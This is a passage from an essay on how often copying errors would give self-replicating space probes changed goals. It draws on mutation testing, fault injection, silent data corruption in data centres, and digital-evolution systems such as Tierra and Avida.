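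A builder who cares what the probes do should probably prefer the outcome Chen and colleagues warn against, in which predators depend on the original probes, because some of the originals then survive. Predators that can mine would replace them all. Chen and colleagues also suggest only that the two systems might be linked, by analogy with viruses in which one mutation affects both how easily they spread and how severe the disease is. Still, the possibility is a useful caution for designers, because one error can change both a safeguard and an important ability if they share code. That could make mutants either less viable or more dangerous.

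### Wearing out without a wrong bit

Kowald (2015), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, argues that self-replicating probes would die out before they could fill the galaxy. Machines cut, weld and solder with limited accuracy, and in these probes slightly inaccurate machines build the next set of machines. Biologists studied the same problem in ribosomes, which build a cell's proteins, including those in new ribosomes. If accuracy is below a threshold, each generation is worse than the last until production collapses, which is called an error catastrophe. Living cells normally stay above the threshold.

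In Kowald's model, the working quality of a probe after n generations is

S(n) = q^n

with q = 0.95, so each generation loses 5% of its function. A probe can no longer reproduce when S falls below 0.1. Since 0.95^44 is about 0.105 and 0.95^45 is about 0.099, the line ends after 45 generations. With stars five light years apart, the probes never get beyond 225 light years. They also slow down on the way, because the time needed to build a copy is 425/(S − 0.1) years. That is 500 years for the first generation and rises steeply as S approaches 0.1. The first 100 light years take 29,000 years, and the next 100 take another 114,000.

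The collapse follows from the assumption that q is below 1, but its timing depends heavily on the value of q. With q = 0.99 the line lasts 230 generations and reaches about 1,150 light years, and with q = 0.999 it reaches about 11,500. Kowald accepts that engineers could avoid the collapse with better quality control, but he guesses that they would not bother, because they would want results within their own lifetimes and accurate manufacture takes longer.

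Kowald says that the decline happens "without a single bit being changed" in the probe's computers. Every probe in his model has the same goal as the first but becomes steadily worse at pursuing it, so the model is not evidence that errors in goal code are usually lethal. However, worn equipment might also write memory less accurately, which would raise u.

### Error correction and the claim of brittleness

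Alex Ellery, an engineer at Carleton University, thinks good engineering can prevent probes from mutating. *Self-replicating probes are imminent* (Ellery, 2022) relies mainly on error-correcting code, which stores extra bits so that a computer can detect and repair mistakes. One of his examples is the Golay code, which stores 12 bits of data in 23 and can repair up to three errors among them.

Suppose a million-bit goal code uses this scheme and each stored bit has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong after copying. A block fails only if at least four of its 23 bits are wrong, which has a probability of about 9 × 10^-21. The goal code has about 83,000 blocks, so u is about 7 × 10^-16. Over 10^11 copyings, the expected number of probes with faulty goal code is about 0.00007, so the value of g would hardly matter.

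This supports Ellery's claim for independent errors in stored bits, but it does not cover errors with a common cause, such as a radiation burst that corrupts many neighbouring bits or a faulty decoder that damages every block it reads. When the Golay code fails, the decoder does not detect the failure, because any pattern of 23 bits differs from some valid block in at most three bits. The decoder picks the wrong block, and several of the 12 data bits may change together. Ellery also suggests read-only memory to keep a probe from departing from its instructions. That would stop a probe from rewriting its own goals, but each offspring still needs a newly written memory.

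*Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* calls the result "genetic integrity" and says it eliminates both error catastrophe and an arms race between predators and prey. The claim about error catastrophe does not answer Kowald, whose probes already have perfect software. The paper's separate proposal to maintain manufacturing quality through precise measurement and calibration is a better reply to him.

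Ellery's second argument is that the mission is too short for a complex ecology of predators and prey to evolve. He calculates that if each probe makes two offspring, 24 generations give 424 billion probes. Like Drexler's condition, this argument concerns long series of changes, but a single error could produce a value mutant. The short mission does limit the damage from such mutants, because most of them would appear when it is nearly over. The number of probes at least doubles each generation, so at least half of all copying happens in the last one.

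A limit on generations could restrict how far mutant probes spread. Ellery (2022), in *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines*, bases the idea on telomeres, the ends of chromosomes, which shorten as a cell line divides until its cells can no longer divide. If probes may copy themselves for only 24 generations, a mutant that appears in the 20th has four left. If each probe makes two offspring in each generation, the mutant and its descendants would number at most 81. The limit works whatever the mutant's new goal is, as long as the error has not also damaged the generation counter.

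Ellery's 2022 paper on imminent probes claims directly that a mutation would probably cause "abject failure due to brittleness" and not "enhanced performance". The paper gives no data for this, and comparing only failure with enhanced performance leaves out mutants with changed values, which need not perform better than their parents.

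## Ordinary programs under random edits and bit flips

Ellery's claim that mutation mostly ends in abject failure is about machines that nobody has built, but engineers have tested something similar on ordinary software. For more than forty years they have made small changes to working programs and recorded the results, and they also flip bits in running programs. These tests show how often a random change breaks a program, but they bear on g only indirectly, because the programs don't copy themselves and have no real goals.

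### Mutation testing

Programmers check a program with a test suite, a set of inputs for which they know the right outputs. Mutation testing checks the suite itself. A tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small change such as a plus sign turned into a minus, and runs the tests on every mutant. A mutant is "killed" if it fails a test that the original passes. One that passes every test is "live" and may point to a gap in the tests.

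Some live mutants, called equivalent mutants, behave exactly like the original program, so no test can kill them. For example, a program might pick the larger of two numbers with the rule "if a > b, return a, otherwise return b". Changing > to >= makes no difference, because when a and b are equal, returning either gives the same result. No general procedure can decide whether two programs are equivalent, so people often have to judge by hand. Schuler and Zeller (2012) did this for 140 mutations that the tests of seven Java programs had not detected. Each mutation took about 15 minutes to assess, and 45% were equivalent.

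Equivalent mutants make up a much smaller share of all mutants than of survivors, since tests kill most non-equivalent mutants. In *Equivalent Mutants in the Wild*, Kushigian, Kaufman and colleagues (2024) inspected 1,992 mutants from seven Java projects and estimated that the equivalent share ranged from 1.8% to 5.2% across projects, with a median of 3%. *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (2026) cites a range of 4% to 39%. The share depends partly on the edits a tool makes. Some older tools replaced a number with its absolute value, which changes nothing if the number is never negative.

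In the seven projects, the tests ran the changed code in about 329,000 mutants and killed 76% of them. By Kushigian and colleagues' estimates, at most about one in six survivors is equivalent to the original program. The rest behave differently from it in some situation that the tests don't check.

### How many random changes leave a program working

*Software mutational robustness* (Schulte, Fry and colleagues, 2013) calls a change neutral if the altered program still compiles and passes all its tests. Neutral mutants therefore include both equivalent mutants and programs that do the same job in a different way. For example, quicksort, a common sorting method, splits a list in two and sorts each part, so a mutant that sorts the parts in the opposite order gives the same result.

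The study covered 22 programs: four short sorting programs, four benchmark programs that came with thousands of tests from testing researchers, and 14 pieces of production software, such as the search tool grep. Each mutant had one random change, which copied a piece of code to another place, deleted a piece, or swapped two pieces. These operators come from genetic programming, a technique for evolving programs, and they never write new code. A piece was either a statement in the source code or a single instruction in the assembly code, which a compiler produces and which is close to machine language.

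For each program, the researchers made at least 200 mutants with each operator at both levels. They changed only code that the tests run, since a change anywhere else would pass automatically. When several edits to the source produced the same assembly code, they counted those edits as one mutant.

On average, 36.8% of the mutants were neutral, with 33.9% for source code and 39.6% for assembly code. No program scored below 21.2% at either level, and the highest figure was 90.4%, for the assembly code of an image library called tiff.

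The obvious objection is that weak tests inflate these figures. A test can run a line of code without checking what the line did, and tiff had only ten tests. Schulte and colleagues anticipated this and compared programs whose tests differed greatly in quality:

| Programs | Share of statements the tests run | Neutral mutants |
|---|---|---|
| Four sorting programs | 100% | 26.7% |
| Four benchmark programs | 82–96% | 29.8% |
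| 14 production programs | 38% on average | 43.7% |

Programs with better tests have fewer neutral mutants, but more than a fifth of mutants are neutral even when the tests are thorough. Schulte and colleagues also examined 35 neutral mutants of a bubble sort by hand, and all 35 sorted correctly. Twelve printed different spacing between the numbers, ten changed internal values that had no effect on the result, and six did some unnecessary work. At least 29 of the 35 were not equivalent to the original program.

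Later work gives the objection more support. In *Automatic Software Diversity in the Light of Test Suites* (2015), the share of neutral variants tended to fall as more tests covered the edited spot. In *Ripples of a Mutation* (2024), Du, Palepu and Jones followed 43,577 mutants of ten Java projects through 1.1 million test runs and compared their memory contents with the original program's. On average, about half of the surviving mutants changed memory in a way that the existing tests could have caught if they had checked for it. In *Leveraging Propagated Infection to Crossfire Mutants* (2024), the same researchers reported that they could detect up to 84% of surviving mutants by extending existing tests.

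The figure for production software is therefore probably too high. But a difference in memory isn't necessarily a fault, as the harmless changes to the bubble sort show. The sorting programs give the most trustworthy figure, because their tests are thorough and people can check the results by eye. About a quarter of random changes to them were neutral, so even small, well-tested programs are less brittle than Ellery's remark suggests. For a probe, this limits g to at most about three quarters, which is too high a limit to show that g is tiny.

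A mutant can also pass every test and still behave differently from its parent. Schulte and colleagues planted five bugs in each of 11 programs and made 5,000 neutral mutants of each program, using tests that did not detect the bugs. They then ran extra tests that did, and found that in eight of the programs at least one mutant had repaired a bug. The average was about 19 such mutants per program. *Neutral Networks Enable Distributed Search in Evolution* (Renzullo, Forrest and Moses, 2017) likewise reports several different repairs of one bug among 200 neutral variants of look, a small dictionary program. These researchers were searching for improvements, but a harmful change could pass the original tests in the same way. For example, a probe whose aim had changed only for some rare kind of planet would probably pass inspection at the shipyard.

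Neutral changes can also accumulate. Schulte and colleagues started with a sorting program of fewer than 200 lines of assembly code, made one random change after another, and discarded every mutant that failed a test. After 250 changes they still had 100 programs that sorted correctly. A line of probes could similarly drift far from the original code without any visible change in behaviour, as long as the broken ones were eliminated.

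### How killed mutants fail

A mutant counts as killed if it fails at least one test, whether it crashes at once or runs smoothly and gives a wrong answer.

The bubble sort gives a rough idea of how often mutants fail without crashing. Schulte and colleagues also tried a minimal test that required only that the program compile and run without crashing. Of the mutants, 84.8% passed it, but only about 26% passed the proper tests. So nearly 60% of all mutants ran without crashing but failed to sort correctly, which is about four in five of those that failed the proper tests.

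Larger programs seem to crash more often. Du, Palepu and Jones (2023), in *To Kill a Mutant*, found that crashes contributed substantially to kills. In *Ripples of a Mutation*, 25% to 53% of failing runs, depending on the project, showed a problem as soon as the mutated function ended, typically because the function raised an error instead of returning a value. In the rest, the function returned normally, though some of these runs may have crashed later.

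Programmers had built in many of the early stops deliberately. In one project, 57% of them came from checks that halt the program when a value makes no sense. In 1949, von Neumann noted a preference for stopping at errors, which modern programmers evidently still share. A probe's builders could add similar checks to its goal code, such as one that halts the planner at any negative score. An error that changed a score from 5 to −3 would then be lethal, but one that changed it from 5 to 1 would still pass the check.

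### Flipped bits in running programs

Mutation testing imitates programmers' mistakes, while fault injection imitates the effects of radiation, unstable voltage and defective chips. An engineer records the output of a normal run, called the golden run, then repeats the run with one or more bits deliberately corrupted. There are four usual outcomes:

- **Masked:** the output is the same as in the golden run.
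- **Crash:** the program stops with an error.
- **Hang:** the program never finishes, and the engineer stops it after a time limit.
- **Silent data corruption:** the program finishes normally but its output is wrong.

The mix of outcomes depends on the amount of damage. *CHAOS* (2026), which describes a tool for injecting faults into a simulated processor, reports fewer hangs at high fault rates, because heavily damaged programs crash before they can hang.

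*BitIR* (Dunlavy, Papka and Lan, 2026) is an unusually complete study of single flips. It took eight ordinary programs for graphics processors (GPUs), including one that rotates a matrix and one that searches for a path. It flipped every bit at every eligible point, about 140,000 flips in all, and ran each altered program on chips from three makers. It inserted each flip into the program's code before the final stage of compilation, so the flip happens whenever that point in the program runs. In this respect the flip resembles an inherited error more than a single hit from a cosmic ray.

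Weighting each program by its number of flips gives these overall shares:

| Chip maker | Masked | Finished with wrong output | Crashed or hung |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | 40% | 48% | 12% |
| Intel | 72% | 21% | 7% |
| AMD | 6% | 49% | 45% |

Some of the runs with wrong outputs also raised an error flag. Those that raised none made up 16.3% of all runs on NVIDIA chips, 14.5% on Intel and 12.5% on AMD.

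Although the programs and the flips were the same, only 10.4% of the flips had the same outcome on all three makers' chips. In the matrix program, flips in memory addresses crashed or hung 79% of the runs on NVIDIA chips. On Intel and AMD chips, the program finished with a wrong result after about 94% of these flips, because the altered address often sent the data to another valid place in memory. How brittle a program is therefore depends on the compiler and the chip as well as on the code. Two probes with identical goal code but different processors could have quite different values of g.

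### Wrong answers in data centres

Silent data corruption also happens outside the laboratory. Facebook's *Mitigating the effects of silent data corruption at scale* (2021) describes a database that was missing rows. Engineers traced the loss to a processor that sometimes calculated a file's size as zero during decompression when the file wasn't empty. The file's contents then disappeared without any error message.

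Large operators report that about one processor in a thousand produces silent errors, according to Chatzopoulos, Karystinos and colleagues (2025) in *Veritas*. In Meta's data centres, system crashes are at least two to three times as frequent as silent corruptions.

Chatzopoulos and colleagues simulated about 225,000 defective chips running 30 programs. Faults in the circuits that add whole numbers were the least likely to corrupt results silently. Programs use these circuits to work out memory addresses and count repetitions, so a wrong sum tends to send the program to an invalid address, where it crashes. In sorting and searching programs, faults in the multiplier caused about a hundred times as many silent errors as faults in the adding circuits. This is partly because multipliers are about 30 times larger and so more likely to contain the defect, but their results also tend to go into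 the output without affecting what the program does next.

This difference matters for a goal stored as a table of scores, because the planner only compares the scores with one another. An error there is therefore less likely to crash the program than an error in an address or a loop counter. Crash rates for whole programs probably overstate how often an error in such a table would be lethal.

### What neither method counts

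Both methods compare a program's output with the right answer, but they don't test whether a wrong answer serves some other end. Consider a bubble sort that swaps neighbouring numbers whenever the left one is larger. If an edit changes the comparison from > to <, the program sorts every list in descending order. Mutation testing counts this mutant as killed, just like mutants that crash or leave the list half sorted.

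Silent data corruption is the closest either method comes to counting value mutants, because the program keeps working but its output is wrong. But most wrong outputs, such as a matrix with numbers in the wrong places, are just damage and not the result of a competent attempt at a different task. Nor did the faulty processor pursue the loss of database rows. If the files had been stored in another format, nothing in the system would have looked for a new way to lose them. These faults created no new aim by Armstrong's standard, which requires similar outcomes from different starting points.

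Somebody could measure this with fairly little effort by running the killed mutants that don't crash on thousands of new inputs and checking whether their outputs consistently maximise or minimise anything. This would pick out the descending sort but not the half-sorted lists. The fraction of all mutants picked out this way would be a rough counterpart of g for programs that don't reproduce.

### A two-line probe

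A toy program shows how the outcomes can divide. Suppose that a probe runs these two lines over and over:

`target = argmax(value)`

`if metal >= need: copy() else: mine()`

The list `value` holds a score for how interesting each nearby site is to survey, and `argmax` picks the site with the highest score. The probe flies there, surveys it and runs the second line. If the refined metal on board weighs at least as much as a copy requires, the probe builds one. Otherwise it mines. The probe starts with no metal, every site has enough ore, and each copy inherits both lines, including any errors.

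Here are ten single edits, sorted into neutral errors, broken probes, infertile probes and value mutants:

| Edit | What the probe does | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the first line | Picks the same site twice | Neutral |
| `>=` becomes `>` | Acts differently only if the metal weighs exactly what it needs | Neutral |
| `argmax` becomes `argmaz` | Halts at an unknown name | Broken |
| `target` becomes `tarfet` | Halts because navigation has no target | Broken |
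| `:` after `need` becomes `;` | Never starts, because the line is not valid code | Broken |
| `>=` becomes `<=` | Keeps trying to build copies without enough metal | Infertile |
| `copy()` becomes `copy` | Names the copying routine but never runs it | Infertile |
| Delete `else: mine()` | Never gathers metal | Infertile |
| `argmax` becomes `argmin` | Surveys the least interesting site every time | Value mutant |
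| `value` becomes `distance`, another list in the program | Surveys the farthest site every time | Value mutant |

The `argmin` probe navigates, mines and copies itself as well as its parent did, but it seeks the site its parent would have ranked worst. A mutation test would count it as killed, like the `argmaz` probe, which can't choose a site at all.

Two of the ten edits produce value mutants, but that proportion applies only to this example. Ten misspellings would probably produce none. The `argmin` probe is viable only because every site has ore. If the scores measured how much metal a site contained, the same edit would send the probe to the site with the least metal, and it might never copy itself.

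The result also depends on how the probe stores its program. If it stores the two lines as ordinary text, changing `argmax` to `argmin` takes four bit flips. Four of the edits in the table need only one flip (`x` to `z`, `g` to `f`, `:` to `;`, and `>` to `<`). Three of these break the probe and one makes it infertile.

In compiled code, a single flipped bit can turn `argmax` into `argmin`. A compiled `argmax` typically goes through the scores and uses a "jump if less or equal" instruction to skip each one that is no higher than the best so far. On the x86 processors common in PCs and servers, that instruction differs from "jump if greater" by one bit. If that bit flips, the program skips the higher scores instead and ends with the lowest.

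## Evolving and self-copying programs

Genetic programming uses random changes to write programs. A computer starts with a population of random programs, scores each one on a task, and builds the next generation from the best, altering some at random (mutation) and swapping pieces between others (crossover). The software that runs the experiment does all the copying. In another line of research, which began around 1990, the programs must copy themselves, which makes them the closest experimental match to a mutated probe.

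### Errors that vanish before the output

Offspring in genetic programming are often worse than their parents. The parents are the best of their generation, so more changes would harm them than improve them. A piece of one program also rarely fits where it lands in another. If one program computes (J + 1) × J and another computes 3 − J, putting the 3 in place of J + 1 gives 3 × J, which resembles neither parent.

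In large programs, however, many errors make no difference. *Failed Disruption Propagation in Integer Genetic Programming* (Langdon, 2022) reports an experiment on ten programs bred to produce the Fibonacci sequence (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on). Each program is a tree in which numbers enter at the leaves, each branching point combines two numbers into one, and the root gives the answer. After 1,000 generations, the trees had between 771 and 131,159 points. Langdon ran each tree on 20 test cases and, at every point in turn, replaced the correct value with a random number. Of these 9.7 million errors, 99.7% left the answer unchanged. Adding 1 to the correct value instead had almost the same result.

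The errors vanish because most operations destroy information. Zero times any number is zero, for example, so an error in the other number disappears. Langdon looked at the cases where the error from adding 1 disappeared at the same point in all 20 tests. A fifth of these errors disappeared at a multiplication by zero. The rest disappeared at a function that looks up one of the program's earlier answers, nearly always because it returned the same default value with or without the error.

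An error deep in the tree affects the output only if it survives every operation between it and the root. In Langdon's trees, 18% to 28% of the surviving errors disappeared at each level, so 14 to 23 levels were enough to eliminate 99% of them. *Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations* (2017) explains that each operation dilutes a leaf's influence by mixing it with that of other leaves. In *Dissipative Polynomials* (2021), Langdon, Petke and Clark extend this to software in general and expect changes deep inside a program to be typically invisible from outside.

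That is plausible for long calculations, but 99.7% is far too high for ordinary software. Langdon set no limit on the size of the trees, and they filled up with useless code. In the smallest tree, 7.5% of the errors changed an answer in at least one test, compared with about 0.1% in the largest. He also corrupted values during a run rather than editing the code. In Schulte and colleagues' short sorting programs, only about a quarter of random edits were neutral.

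A goal table would probably be shallow in Langdon's sense, with few operations between an error and the output. In the two-line probe, `argmax` is the only operation between a score and the choice of a destination, so only that step can cancel an error in a score. Sensor readings would pass through much longer calculations, where an error could be cancelled at more steps. Errors in goal code may therefore be neutral less often than errors elsewhere in the same machine.

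Some edits reverse a program completely. *Phenotype Search Trajectory Networks for Linear Genetic Programming* (2022) reports the effect of one edit to each of a million random programs made of logic instructions. Each program gives a yes or no for each of the eight possible combinations of three inputs, so its output is eight bits. Of the edits, 73.8% left the output unchanged. Most of the others changed it slightly, but a substantial number changed four bits or even all eight, which reverses every answer. These programs weren't written or evolved for a purpose, but a reversed program is related to its original much as `argmin` is to `argmax`.

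### Tierra

The ecologist Thomas Ray presented Tierra in 1991, a simulated computer whose memory fills with programs that copy themselves, sometimes with errors, and compete for space and processor time.

Ray thought that ordinary machine code was too brittle to evolve. A typical instruction contains a number, such as the address of the next instruction to run, so a machine with 32-bit instructions has about four billion possible ones. A random change usually produces an instruction that makes no sense in context. DNA, by comparison, has 64 three-letter words. Ray therefore gave Tierra only 32 instructions, none containing a number, so that every five-bit pattern is a valid instruction.

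He also replaced numerical addresses with patterns. A short series of do-nothing instructions, which come in two kinds, follows each jump instruction, and the program continues from the nearest place that has the complementary series. If an error inserts an extra instruction, everything after it shifts by one position. A numerical address would then point to the wrong place, but a jump that searches for a pattern still finds its target.

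Ray started Tierra with a hand-written program of 80 instructions. It finds the patterns that mark its two ends, calculates its length, and calls a copying routine. Programs of 45 instructions soon appeared that had no copying routine. These parasites searched nearby memory for the pattern that marks the routine and ran a neighbour's routine instead. A single flipped bit could produce a parasite by turning a pattern in the middle of the 80-instruction program into the pattern that marks its end.

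A parasite can't reproduce on its own, but it thrives among complete programs because a shorter program takes less time to copy. So whether an error is lethal can depend on which other programs are nearby. A probe that had lost its factory could still reproduce if it could use another probe's, but not if it arrived alone at a new star.

### Avida

Many later experiments have used Avida, in which Hasegawa also ran his von Neumann replicator. An ordinary Avida organism is a loop of instructions with no separate description of itself. It copies itself one instruction at a time into new memory and then divides. Sometimes the copy contains a random instruction in place of the right one.

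Avida organisms can also earn extra processor time by performing logic tasks. The system supplies random 32-bit numbers, and an organism performs the task AND, for example, if it returns a number with 1s exactly where both inputs have 1s. The only logic instruction is `nand`, so programs have to build all the tasks from it. Errors can therefore affect an organism's copying, its tasks or both. *Genetically integrated traits and rugged adaptive landscapes in digital organisms* counts a mutation as neutral if it doesn't affect the organism's fitness, harmful if it slows copying, and lethal if it stops it.

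A random Avida program can almost never copy itself. In *The genotype-phenotype map of an evolving digital organism*, Fortuna, Zaman and colleagues (2017) generated random programs of 100 instructions until they had 1,000 that could. They had to generate 1.5 billion, so fewer than one in a million was viable. None of the 1,000 performed a task.

A copying error, however, produces a close relative of a working program, which is far more likely to be viable than a random program. With 26 possible instructions at each of 100 places, every organism has 2,500 relatives that differ from it by one instruction. Fortuna and colleagues sorted these into those that could not copy themselves, those that performed the same tasks as the original, and those that still copied themselves but performed different tasks. Organisms with more complex tasks had fewer relatives that performed the same tasks and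 more in each of the other two groups. Complex tasks use more of the 100 instructions, which leaves fewer places where an error has no effect.

Most of the viable relatives with different tasks had probably lost at least one task, because Fortuna and colleagues found that errors remove tasks much more easily than they add them. An organism that loses a task but keeps copying itself is like a probe that stops surveying planets and does nothing instead, which changes its behaviour but hardly gives it a new aim.

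Complexity can also make copying errors less harmful. *Genome complexity, robustness and genetic interactions in digital organisms* (1999) reports an experiment with millions of mutations in two kinds of organism. Researchers had selected the simple kind only for fast copying, and the complex kind for performing mathematical operations as well. On average, single mutations did less damage to the complex organisms. This seems to contradict Fortuna and colleagues, but their organisms all had the same length, and the simple ones had not been bred for speed alone. Selection for speed tends to remove everything except the copying code, so almost any error damages something essential. The complex organisms have the same advantage as a probe with a large D.

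### Survival of the flattest

At high mutation rates, a slow copier that withstands errors can beat a fast one that doesn't. Wilke and Adami (2003), in *Evolution of mutational robustness*, explain why with two strains. One in ten mutations is neutral in strain A and one in five in strain B, and all other mutations are lethal. If half of all offspring have a mutation, 55% of A's offspring are viable (the 50% without a mutation and a tenth of the rest), compared with 60% of B's.

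A strain's growth rate is its copying speed times the share of its offspring that are viable. Suppose strain A copies itself 1.5 times as fast as strain B. All unmutated offspring are viable, but only 10% of A's mutants are, compared with 20% of B's. If half of all offspring have a mutation, A grows faster, with a rate of 1.5 × 0.55 = 0.825 compared with B's 0.6. If every offspring has a mutation, B grows faster, with a rate of 0.2 compared with A's 1.5 × 0.1 = 0.15. The two rates are equal when about 91% of offspring have a mutation.

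At high mutation rates, a strain that copies itself quickly can lose to a slower one whose mutants stay closer to it in fitness. This effect is called "survival of the flattest" because biologists often picture fitness as the height of a landscape in which neighbouring points differ by one mutation. The fast strain sits on a high, narrow peak and the slower one on a low, flat peak. *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates* (2001) describes a test of the effect in Avida. The researchers took 40 ancestors and bred two populations from each, one with four times the mutation rate of the other. In 12 of the pairs, the organism from the low-rate population copied itself at least 50% faster than its partner, and in two of these it was more than ten times faster. When the researchers made the partners in these 12 pairs compete, the fast copier always won at low mutation rates and the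 slow one at high rates.

The programs that outcompete others at high mutation rates seem to have gained redundancy and given up highly optimised functions. In *Evolution of robustness in digital organisms*, Edlund and Adami found that in many cases up to 30% of mutations became neutral as organisms adapted to a high mutation rate.

"Neutral" here refers only to reproduction, so a probe with a changed goal that copied itself as fast as its parent would count as neutral. Selection for robustness would therefore protect the probe's copying but not its goal, and more mutants with changed goals might survive. Competent engineers would keep errors far too rare for this selection to matter within one mission, but it could matter in a line of probes that had lost its error correction.

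### Mutants that reverse their tasks

*Evolution takes multiple paths to evolvability when facing environmental change* (Kumawat, Lalejini and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment that comes closest to counting value mutants. One Avida environment rewarded one set of logic tasks and penalised another, and a second environment did the reverse. Populations evolved for about 30,000 generations, either in one environment or in a changing one. Kumawat and colleagues then took the most common organism from each population and made every possible change of one or two instructions, which gave more than three million mutants per organism. They counted the mutants that could still copy themselves and had switched to exactly the opposite set of tasks.

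| Environment during evolution | Reversed mutants (median) | Share of all mutants |
|---|---|---|
| Always the first | 1 | 1 in 3 million |
| Always the second | 0 | None |
| Switched about every 300 generations | 4,556 | 0.15% |
| Switched about every 30 generations | 45,802.5 | 1.5% |
| Rewards redrawn at random about every 30 generations | 16 | 0.0005% |

These organisms all had the same length and used the same instructions, yet the share of reversed mutants varied by a factor of more than 40,000. Regular switching favours lineages that can change over quickly, and in the lineages that result, one or two instructions decide which set of tasks an organism performs. So no single value of g could apply to every program in a language, let alone to every machine.

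A probe built for one purpose looks more like an organism from a constant environment, which suggests a very small g. But engineers may deliberately build in the kind of switch that evolution had to find. A probe that mines at some stars and surveys at others needs a switch between two complete sets of behaviour, and one error could leave it stuck on one set. A sign bit in a goal table is also a switch of this kind.

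The count leaves out important cases, including mutants that dropped only one of their tasks and those that kept an old task while gaining new ones. Only about 2,500 of the mutants had a single change, so nearly all the reversed organisms in the 1.5% had two errors.

When the environment switched every 300 generations, organisms that evolved at higher mutation rates had fewer reversed mutants. Kumawat and colleagues attribute this to the same selection for robustness seen in survival of the flattest. Robustness protected the tasks here because organisms that performed them copied themselves faster. Selection would not protect a probe's survey of planets in this way unless the survey helped the probe reproduce.

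### Copiers that arise from random bytes

Ray wrote Tierra's first program by hand. In 2024, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and colleagues reported in *Computational Life* that self-copying programs can also arise from random code. Their computer repeatedly joined two short programs end to end, ran the result and split it in two again. A program that happened to overwrite its partner with itself became more common, even though nothing in the system rewarded copying.

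The follow-up, *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues, 2026), added the task of computing a formula, such as n + 1, from an input n. Each program had 32 bytes of code for the Z80, a microprocessor from the 1970s. Programs that gave correct answers were paired with other programs more often, but they still had to copy themselves.

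The first copiers to spread used all 32 bytes to copy themselves. Later ones used a Z80 instruction that copies a block of memory, and needed only a few bytes. To compare them, Cicala and colleagues replaced one random byte, let the program copy itself, and repeated this up to eight times. Block copiers remained able to copy themselves significantly more often. In the block copier they tested, 28 of the 32 bytes have no effect on copying, so at least 87.5% of single-byte changes must leave its ability to copy itself intact.

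A block copier's spare bytes can hold code for the task, rather like D in von Neumann's machine. Cicala and colleagues did not measure how often an error changes the task but leaves the copying intact. However, they print several evolved programs, and readers can use the Z80's instruction codes to work out what particular errors would do.

The program for n + 1 has nine working bytes. The first six copy all nine into the partner, the seventh adds 1 to n, and the last two deliver the result and stop. The seventh byte is 00010100, and flipping each of its bits in turn gives these results:

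| Seventh byte after the flip | Output |
|---|---|
| 00010101 | n − 1 |
| 00011100, 00000100, 00110100 or 10010100 | n |
| 00010110 or 01010100 | The same number for every n |
| 00010000 | No proper answer, because the program runs until time is up |

All eight mutants still copy themselves, including the error, because the copying comes before the altered byte. Five of them compute a different formula as reliably as their parent computed n + 1. If one bit flips in the copying code instead, changing the sixth byte from 10110000 to 10100000, the program still computes n + 1 correctly but cannot reproduce, because it copies one byte instead of nine.

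These results come from two bytes of one program, chosen because they show the separation clearly. The separation is weaker in other programs. In those that evolved to compute n² and n² + n, the processor reads the same two bytes in two ways. During the test of the formula, they are part of an instruction that loads a number. When the program meets a partner, it jumps to a different starting point, and the two bytes become the instruction that copies the block. An error there could disrupt both the calculation and the copying. These programs also skip the copying during the test, so testing the formula alone would not show whether a mutant could still reproduce.

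### Habits instead of goals

None of these programs represents a goal. The mutant that outputs n − 1 behaves differently, but if something blocked its usual calculation, it would not search for another, so by Armstrong's standard it has no aim. In a probe with a goal table, a planner would turn one changed number into a series of competent actions. An Avida organism has no planner, so an error has to alter the instructions that produce its behavior, and those instructions must still work together afterwards. Avida may therefore understate how easily an error could redirect a probe whose goal is separate from its skills.

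The languages used in Tierra and Avida, however, make viable mutants more likely. A random edit to ordinary source code often produces invalid code, which can't happen in either system, because the designers wanted programs to evolve. In *Design of Evolvable Computer Languages*, Ofria, Adami and Collier (2002) compared pattern-matching methods and instruction set sizes by their effect on the rate of evolution. Avida programs also acquire tasks easily. In *The effects of low-impact mutations in digital organisms*, all but two of the logic tasks appeared through mutation alone, without any reward, because single instructions perform most of the computation.

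Nobody designed the Z80 to evolve, so Cicala and colleagues' programs are a partial answer to Ray's worry about ordinary machine code. But their simulation allows wrong addresses that would crash a program on many real computers. A program's memory has only 64 bytes, and any address beyond the end wraps round to the beginning, so every address is valid.

Most of these organisms also descend from long lines of survivors, a history that Freitas and Merkle say designed machines lack. Tierra's first program is an exception, because Ray wrote it himself. Flipping a single bit in it could still produce a parasite able to reproduce among neighbouring programs, though Ray had designed the language to make such viable mutants more likely.

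## How harmful mutations are in living things

Living things have the evolutionary history that Freitas and Merkle say designed machines lack, so they should be a favourable case for viable mutants. Since the 1960s, biologists have measured what random mutations do to viruses, bacteria, yeast, worms and flies.

### Fitness and the selection coefficient

Fitness is how fast an organism reproduces compared with a standard, usually the unmutated form. Biologists write a mutant's fitness as 1 + s, where s is the selection coefficient. If an unmutated virus leaves 100 offspring per generation and a mutant leaves 90, the mutant's fitness is 0.9 and s is −0.1. If the two start in equal numbers, after ten generations there are about 35 mutants for every 100 unmutated viruses (0.9^10 ≈ 0.35). A neutral mutation has an s of 0, a beneficial one has a positive s, and a lethal one has an s of −1.

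Over thousands of generations, even a tiny disadvantage can eliminate a mutant, so biologists may call a mutation strongly harmful if it lowers fitness by only 1%. In a probe mission of 24 generations, a 1% loss would hardly matter, because the mutant would end with 79% as many descendants as a normal probe. If normal probes make two offspring each, a mutant line keeps growing as long as the mutation lowers fitness by less than 50% (s above −0.5). With a 13% loss (s = −0.13), a mutant launched at the start would have about 590,000 descendants in the 24th generation, compared with 16.8 million for a normal probe. Many mutations that biologists count as harmful would therefore leave a probe viable.

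The distribution of fitness effects gives the share of new mutations at each value of s. It is much more informative than an average, because an average s of −0.5 could mean that every mutation halves fitness, or that half of all mutations are lethal and the rest have no effect.

### Three ways to measure it

In a mutation accumulation experiment, biologists start many lines from one ancestor, keep each population so small that natural selection removes few mutations, and later compare the lines with the ancestor. Domingo-Calap, Cuevas and Sanjuán (2009), in *The Fitness Effects of Random Mutations in Single-Stranded DNA and RNA Bacteriophages*, did this with six phages, viruses that infect bacteria. They repeatedly started a new population from a single plaque, the clear spot that a phage and its descendants make in a layer of bacteria, and used a chemical to speed up mutation. By the end,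 the lines had about 17 mutations each and their fitness had fallen to about 0.3. The average loss was about 5% per mutation.

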